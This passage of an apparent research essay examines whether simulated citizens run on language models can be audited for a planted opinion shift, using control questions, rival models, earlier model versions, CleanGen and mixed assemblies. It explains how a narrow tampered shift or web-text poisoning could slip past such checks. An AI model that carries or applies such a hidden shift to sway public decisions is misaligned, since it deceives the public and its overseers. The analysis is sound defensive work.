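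Matching the human totals on each question doesn't make simulated people realistic. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point, and compared each real respondent's distance to the nearest simulated person with the distance to the nearest other real respondent. A score of 1 would mean that the simulated people were as good as a second human sample. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and still scored between 1.13 and 1.23 after the researchers adjusted their answers to match the human totals on every question. A simple statistical model that used only the totals and the links between pairs of answers scored 1.04 on one survey and 1.09 on the other, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the same respondents.

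A supplier could therefore adjust its simulated citizens until they passed a check of totals, and they might still combine opinions in ways that hardly any real person does. Comparing each simulated citizen with the person it imitates would expose this, but it wouldn't make a planted shift easier to see, because the average of the individual gaps equals the gap in the totals and includes the same unintentional error.

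### Control questions

The commission could try to estimate the innocent error using control questions, for which it already has human answers. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use such questions to work out how much a simulation can tell us about the public. With too many simulated answers, the margin of error becomes so narrow that it excludes the true human figure. The researchers look for the largest number of simulated answers at which this rarely happens on the control questions, then scale it to get an equivalent number of real people.

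On American opinion questions, GPT-4o, the best of the eight models tested, was about as informative as a sample of 58 people. A poll of that size has a margin of error of 13 points, so on this measure the commission couldn't use its 600 simulated citizens to reliably distinguish 45% support from 55%, whether or not the model had been tampered with. Newer models may be as informative as larger samples.

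*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) corrects for unintentional simulation error more directly. In the simplest version of the method, the researcher records the gap between the human and simulated answers on each control question and leaves out the most extreme gaps. Adding the range of the remaining gaps to the simulated answer on the target question gives a range for what a human sample would have said.

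The method assumes task exchangeability, meaning that the target question is effectively a random draw from the same pool as the controls. If so, its gap is equally likely to hold any rank by size among all the gaps, and will usually fall inside the range. Tan and Zrnic tested a fuller version on Americans' ratings of political and social groups, using the 2016 results as controls for 2020. Their ranges contained the true average 97% of the time, but were typically 30 points wide on a 100-point scale. Ranges that treated the simulated answers as real contained the true average 3% of the time.

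With Jang and colleagues' eight questions as controls, the method can guarantee only a seven-in-nine chance that its range contains the human answer. Human answers to those questions ranged from 45 points below the simulated answer to 45 points above it, so the commission's 45% becomes a range from 0% to 90%.

More accurate simulations would give a narrower range, but a planted shift could then make the range wrong. Suppose the commission has 39 control questions, and the simulated citizens are within four points of the public on all of them. The method gives a range of 41% to 49% for the target question, with a stated reliability of 95%. If someone has lowered the simulated answer on that question alone by ten points, the public's real answer is about 55%, which is outside the range. The commission would be more confident in the wrong answer because the simulation did well on the controls.

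The mathematics is sound, but its main assumption, that the target question is drawn at random, fails when an attacker has singled out that question for tampering. Tan and Zrnic prove that their guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how differently the target behaves from the controls. The commission can't calculate that amount without human answers to the target question. They also note that the guarantee holds on average across many possible target questions, not for any particular one.

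If the shift had spread equally to all the controls, it would have done less harm, because their gaps would have included it and the correction would have removed it. This gives an attacker another reason to keep a shift narrow.

Control results also go out of date. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports that the newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of three main measures, so the commission would have to repeat the controls on the exact model it uses.

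The best remedy is to ask real people the target question as well, which needn't take many of them. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that about 100 human responses were enough to correct simulated estimates to within 5% bias. In the example with 39 controls, a survey of 1,000 people would put the public figure between 52% and 58%, entirely above the predicted 41% to 49%. The commission would then know that something made this question differ from the controls, but not whether anyone had planted it.

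### What people would conclude

A survey measures what people think now, which may differ for good reasons from what they would think after deliberating. The obvious benchmark for views after deliberation is a real deliberative poll.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses such polls as a standard for judging how language models influence people. Its 65 proposals come from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. In the study, 4,088 people each chatted with one of six models, either about one group of these proposals or, as a control, about travel. Across the proposals, people who discussed them with a model tended to change their views in the same direction as the poll participants had. The control group showed no such pattern. The match was only partial, because the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans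 closer together and the chats did not.

The study measured how models influence real people, but the commission could use the same proposals to test its simulated citizens. For comparison, it would have before-and-after results from between 393 and 962 real participants in each poll. In principle, 65 proposals would be enough to reveal a ten-point shift across all of them. However, they cover only 12 topics, so the innocent errors are unlikely to be independent. None of the topics is the moral weight of future people, so the commission would have to run its own poll on that.

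A deliberative poll isn't a perfect standard either. Hewitt and colleagues note that someone has to choose the briefing materials, that results go out of date, and that a model might sometimes influence people for the better by giving them information the poll left out. In that last case, a difference from the poll would count against the model even though the model was more accurate.

The problem is much worse for a long reflection, because nobody has data on what people conclude after a century of argument, let alone ten thousand years. A three-day panel on slavery in 1700 would probably have been a poor guide to what most people believed by 1900. If reflection is worth doing, a simulation of it that hasn't been tampered with should sometimes reach conclusions that no panel convened today would reach. The commission couldn't tell these conclusions from planted ones by comparing the simulation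 with people, because nobody has done that much reflecting.

### Letting people decide

The commission could instead treat the simulation as advice and ask a new human panel to ratify the result. This is close to MacAskill's suggestion that AI systems produce the arguments and people judge them. Jang and colleagues also think simulated debates may be more useful for bringing out arguments than for predicting what the public would decide, although they had no benchmark to test whether the arguments reflect real people's perspectives.

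The human panel should vote on the original question, after considering the arguments and before learning how the simulated citizens voted. If the commission instead asks whether "no" is a reasonable conclusion, most people may well agree, but they might equally have agreed that "yes" was reasonable. Such a panel would easily ratify the result on a close question even if the simulated vote had shifted by ten points.

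A tampered model could still influence the vote through the arguments it supplies. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, about 44% of people who discussed policy with a model said it had changed their views. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and the researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone.

The commission can test for this by splitting the panel at random. If 500 people read the arguments from the simulation and another 500 read arguments written by people on both sides, the difference between the two groups' votes would have a standard error of about three points, so a ten-point effect would be clear. Both groups are real people, so the 33-point innocent error doesn't affect the comparison. A difference wouldn't prove tampering, since the simulation might have produced better arguments for one side, but the commission could then look at which arguments had changed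 people's minds.

If the model has not been tampered with, ratification loses some of the benefit the commission hoped to gain from simulating longer reflection, because a conclusion that people would accept only after years of thought will probably fail a vote after a few days. Ratification also protects against tampering in only one direction. If the commission gives weight to future people only when the simulation's result and the panel's vote both support doing so, someone who has biased the model against the change can still block it, even if every panel member supports it.

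## Checking simulated deliberators against other models

Running 600 simulated citizens on another company's model costs far less than recruiting 600 people, and the commission can give both models the same persona prompts, briefing and number of rounds. It could run its whole procedure on models from several developers and look for one that differs from the rest on the moral weight of future people but not on other questions. An attacker who has tampered with one company's model has probably not tampered with the others.

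This audit can mislead because untampered models may disagree so much that their differences hide a planted shift, or they may all agree on a conclusion that real people reject. Both happened in Jang and colleagues' simulation of the Shin-Kori panel.

### How far apart untampered models are

Before any discussion, the six models' shares in favour of resuming construction ranged from 28.7% to 89.0%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. If an auditor compares a suspect model with the average of $k$ rivals, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between untampered models, the standard error of the gap is

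$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}.$$

With five rivals, the standard error is about 23 points, so a planted shift of ten points is only 0.4 of a standard error. Even a thousand rivals would only reduce the standard error to 21 points, because averaging over rivals doesn't remove the suspect model's own unplanted quirks. Qwen3.8 Flash, at 89%, was 41 points above the average of the other five, and even that gap would narrowly miss significance in a conventional test.

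The gap between two models can also depend on details that shouldn't matter much. Jang and colleagues repeated the simulation with an invented name for the plant, no date, and vaguer place names. Support for resuming fell from 69.5% to 43.2% in GPT-6 Luna, but only from 47.0% to 42.8% in GPT-6 Sol. The gap between these two OpenAI models therefore shrank from 22.5 points to 0.4. An auditor who had tested only the original version might have suspected tampering.

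Models agree closely on some questions. The next table shows the eight Korean policy questions again, starting with the one on which the six models agreed most.

| First position (against its alternative) | Human survey | Average of six models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax benefits before cash support | 56% | 7% | 4 points |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70% | 91% | 8 |
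| Flexible work before higher parental-leave benefits | 61% | 93% | 9 |
| Environment before growth | 68% | 89% | 12 |
| Childcare support before curriculum reform | 58% | 73% | 18 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 28% | 20 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 51% | 52% | 22 |
| Looser loan limits before reserved housing | 53% | 50% | 39 |

The models agreed most closely on tax benefits, where they were 49 points off public opinion. They disagreed most on housing loans, where their average was within four points of public opinion. This is partly arithmetic, because the models agree closely only when nearly all their simulated citizens pick the same side, and real Koreans were fairly evenly divided.

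A ten-point departure would be easier to see on a question like the first one, but harder to produce, because the same training moves a lopsided result by fewer points. The commission's question is close, and untampered models are likely to give widely different results on close questions.

### When every rival is wrong

After the simulated debates, all six models favoured halting construction, and the standard deviation between their shares for resuming it had fallen from 21 points to under 7. The real panel's final share for resuming was 59.2%, which was 18 points from the models' average. The most unusual model was 11 points from that average, so an auditor looking for the outlier among the seven results would have picked the human panel.

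The policy questions show the same tendency. On five of the eight, all six models missed the public's figure in the same direction. If the direction of each model's error were an independent coin toss, all six would match on about one question in 32.

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of this problem for opinion surveys. They asked sixteen models from six developers to estimate how people had answered 961 survey questions, and expressed each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. The best model was as accurate as 23 people. All sixteen together would have matched 207 people if their errors were independent, but the best combination matched only 25. On 250 newer poll questions, asked after the models had finished training, the best model matched 49 people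 and the best combination matched 50, compared with 331 if the models' errors were independent.

GPT and Claude models of similar strength had error correlations between 0.68 and 0.81. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. The two strongest models were also closer to each other than to the public. On a two-option question, their average squared distances would correspond to a typical gap of about 7 points between the two models and about 12 points between either model and the public.

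Those models agree much better than the ones in the Shin-Kori simulation, probably because Bang and colleagues mostly asked for percentages directly instead of having models simulate individual people. Tampering might therefore be easier to spot in direct estimates. But training a model to make its simulated citizens answer no could leave its direct estimate of public opinion unaffected.

Disagreement between models gives some warning of error. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used six models to simulate answers to 60 survey questions in 12 countries. When one estimate was off by more than ten points and another wasn't, the models disagreed more about the bad one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, and no measure of disagreement can detect an error that every model makes. This larger study also suggests that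 the neat inverse pattern in the Korean table is not a general rule.

Similar results appear on questions with clear right answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Even unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. On one of the question sets Kohli gave nine models, their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong together.

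### Why rivals make the same mistakes

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests three causes: the companies train on much of the same web text, they use similar human feedback to make models helpful, and the models share a basic architecture. The study doesn't separate these causes. The 0.77 is also probably inflated, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same yes-or-no outcome, so even uninformative forecasts would have correlated errors.

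Shared text seems the most likely of them for political and moral opinions. Models lean the same way quite consistently. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3% of models fell in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass. It also cites work arguing that models reflect their creators' ideology, with Chinese models favouring centralised government. If that is right, a commission could get some variety by using models from developers in different countries, although it would also get those models' censorship.

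There is less evidence on feedback training. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To look for a cause, the researchers trained three small models with reinforcement learning on preferences. The correlation between those models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Preference training alone therefore doesn't seem to cause correlated errors, though three lightly trained small models are weak evidence about the effects of large companies' training.

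Developers also train models on text written by other companies' models, which could spread mistakes directly. None of these studies isolates that effect, but models from different companies can be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture, so choosing the six most accurate models may be a poor way to get six independent opinions.

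Using models from different families gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims by reading their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the activations, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

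A separate question is whether rival models would write the same *arguments* in a discussion. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, when asked for a metaphor about time, mostly gave versions of two ideas, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea plus many rarer ones, with 80.5% of the answers mentioning a river. They also point out that the original study had no human comparison, and that answers to the same prompt score as similar on its measure even when they express different ideas. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. It is too early to assume that all models argue alike, but the commission shouldn't count on six models to supply six different sets of considerations.

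Whatever leads untampered models to agree could also spread a planted stance among them. Slanted text on the public web can reach every developer that scrapes it. A stance planted in one company's model could pass to other models trained on its output, and if the models share a base model, subliminal learning could pass it on even through unrelated data. Comparing the models would then show nothing unusual, because the others would have shifted too.

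### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A better reference is the same model from just before the suspect training. In the notation used for human panels, the gap between the two versions' yes shares is

$$D = \Delta + (e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}}) + s.$$

The innocent errors $e$ now enter only as a difference. If the model's estimate of public opinion was already off by 30 points and still is, those 30 points cancel, leaving the planted shift $\Delta$.

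Chance error $s$ is small. With 600 independent personas in each run, its standard error is at most $\sqrt{0.25/600 + 0.25/600}$, or 2.9 points, so a ten-point shift is about 3.5 standard errors. Using the same 600 personas in both runs lowers the standard error further, to 1.8 points if 15% of them switch from yes to no and 5% switch the other way. The comparison is weaker after a debate, because personas who share a room are not independent. If the 600 are only as informative as 240 independent ones, the standard error rises to 4.6 points and the commission should run several sets of rooms.

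The innocent error will not cancel perfectly. If the two versions' errors are equally large and have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their difference is

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the typical error, roughly 33 points on the Korean policy questions. A correlation of 0.99 leaves about 5 points of innocent difference, but a correlation of 0.9 leaves 15, and the planted shift is lost again. The two versions therefore have to be very close relatives. A model from the same company a year earlier probably won't do.

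An unchanged model's errors are very stable. Jang and colleagues asked the first Shin-Kori question three times on each model, and each model's results varied by 0.4 to 4.4 points, while results across the six models spanned 60 points. Zerhoudi offers a looser analogy. When the same models estimated the difference between two countries, 65% of the error they shared was the same for every country and cancelled out. The average error fell only from 19.9 to 16.6 points, because errors that differ between the two countries don't cancel and can add up. Two versions of one model should have much more in common than two countries do, but nobody seems to have measured how much ordinary training changes the errors of simulated citizens.

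The method also needs an earlier version of the model that the auditor can trust. Finding one is easiest when a distributor has fine-tuned a public model, since anyone can download the original. A company investigating an employee can use the copies it saved during training. But a dishonest developer could hand over a version that already contains the shift. If the web text used in pretraining was poisoned, there may be no clean earlier version. Both versions must also receive whatever activates the shift, so the auditor should replay the commission's saved inputs in full.

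A clear difference would still not prove that anyone planted it. Training on harmless code made Costa and Vicente's simulated people give much more extreme moral answers, so a ten-point change could easily be a side effect. Repeating the training without the suspect examples would show whether those examples caused the change, but not whether anyone chose them for that purpose.

Defences such as CleanGen go beyond testing and replace any word to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a second model does. This works well against a backdoor that makes strange output almost certain. But a backdoor that raises the probability of a no from 45% to 55% increases it by a factor of only 1.2, which may well be too small to trigger a replacement. As Das and colleagues note, such defences also require trust in the second model. If that model came from a rival company, a more sensitive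 version of CleanGen would replace the planted shift with the rival model's own errors, which could be larger.

### Assemblies that mix models

The commission could also divide its 600 citizens equally among six models. Suppose each model would produce 55% yes votes without tampering, but an attacker has lowered one model's share by ten points. The overall yes vote would fall to 53.3%, still a majority. To reverse the result, the attacker would have to push that model below 25% yes.

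That is a shift of 30 points, which means multiplying the odds of a no by about 3.7, compared with 1.5 for a ten-point shift. Yan and colleagues changed the tone of a small model's answers by larger factors, so a shift of this size may be achievable. It might not stand out either, since the standard error for comparing one model with five others was 23 points in the Shin-Kori data. If the compromised model's citizens all said no, the total would fall to 45.8%. A mixed assembly therefore protects well against a subtle shift in one model, but much less well against a crude one.

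Taking the median of the six models' results limits the damage from crude tampering. In the Shin-Kori simulations, the shares of citizens who favoured resuming before discussion have a mean of 54.8% and a median of 49.2%. If someone had tampered with Qwen so that none of its citizens favoured resuming, the mean would have dropped by 15 percentage points and the median by 4. But the mean and median of the untampered results are on opposite sides of 50%, so the commission would have to choose which to use before seeing any answers.

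Mixing models can't correct errors that they all share, such as those in the Shin-Kori debates. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, points out that no way of voting or choosing among models can bring the error rate below the share of problems that all of them get wrong. On open-ended maths and coding problems, all the models failed together at least 2.5 times as often as expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

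Mixing strong and weak models gives more independence but somewhat lowers quality. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just the three leading models from different companies. Weak models may also be worse at playing a particular citizen.

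Seating the models together creates another risk. If every room of six contains one citizen from each model, the compromised model speaks in every room, and Ju and colleagues found that a single persuasive agent can sway a group. Simulated citizens often discount what others say, which may limit this influence. Giving each model its own rooms is probably safer and also lets the commission see each model's result separately, but citizens then hear only arguments written by the model that plays them.

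Whoever chooses the models may also be able to determine the result without tampering with any of them. There are 20 ways to pick three of the six models in the Shin-Kori simulation. If each model's result before discussion gets equal weight, 13 of the 20 produce a majority for resuming construction and 7 produce a majority for halting it. Anyone who had seen the six results could have picked three well-known models and got either answer. The commission can prevent this by fixing its list of models before anyone runs the question on them, and by publishing every model's result alongside the total.
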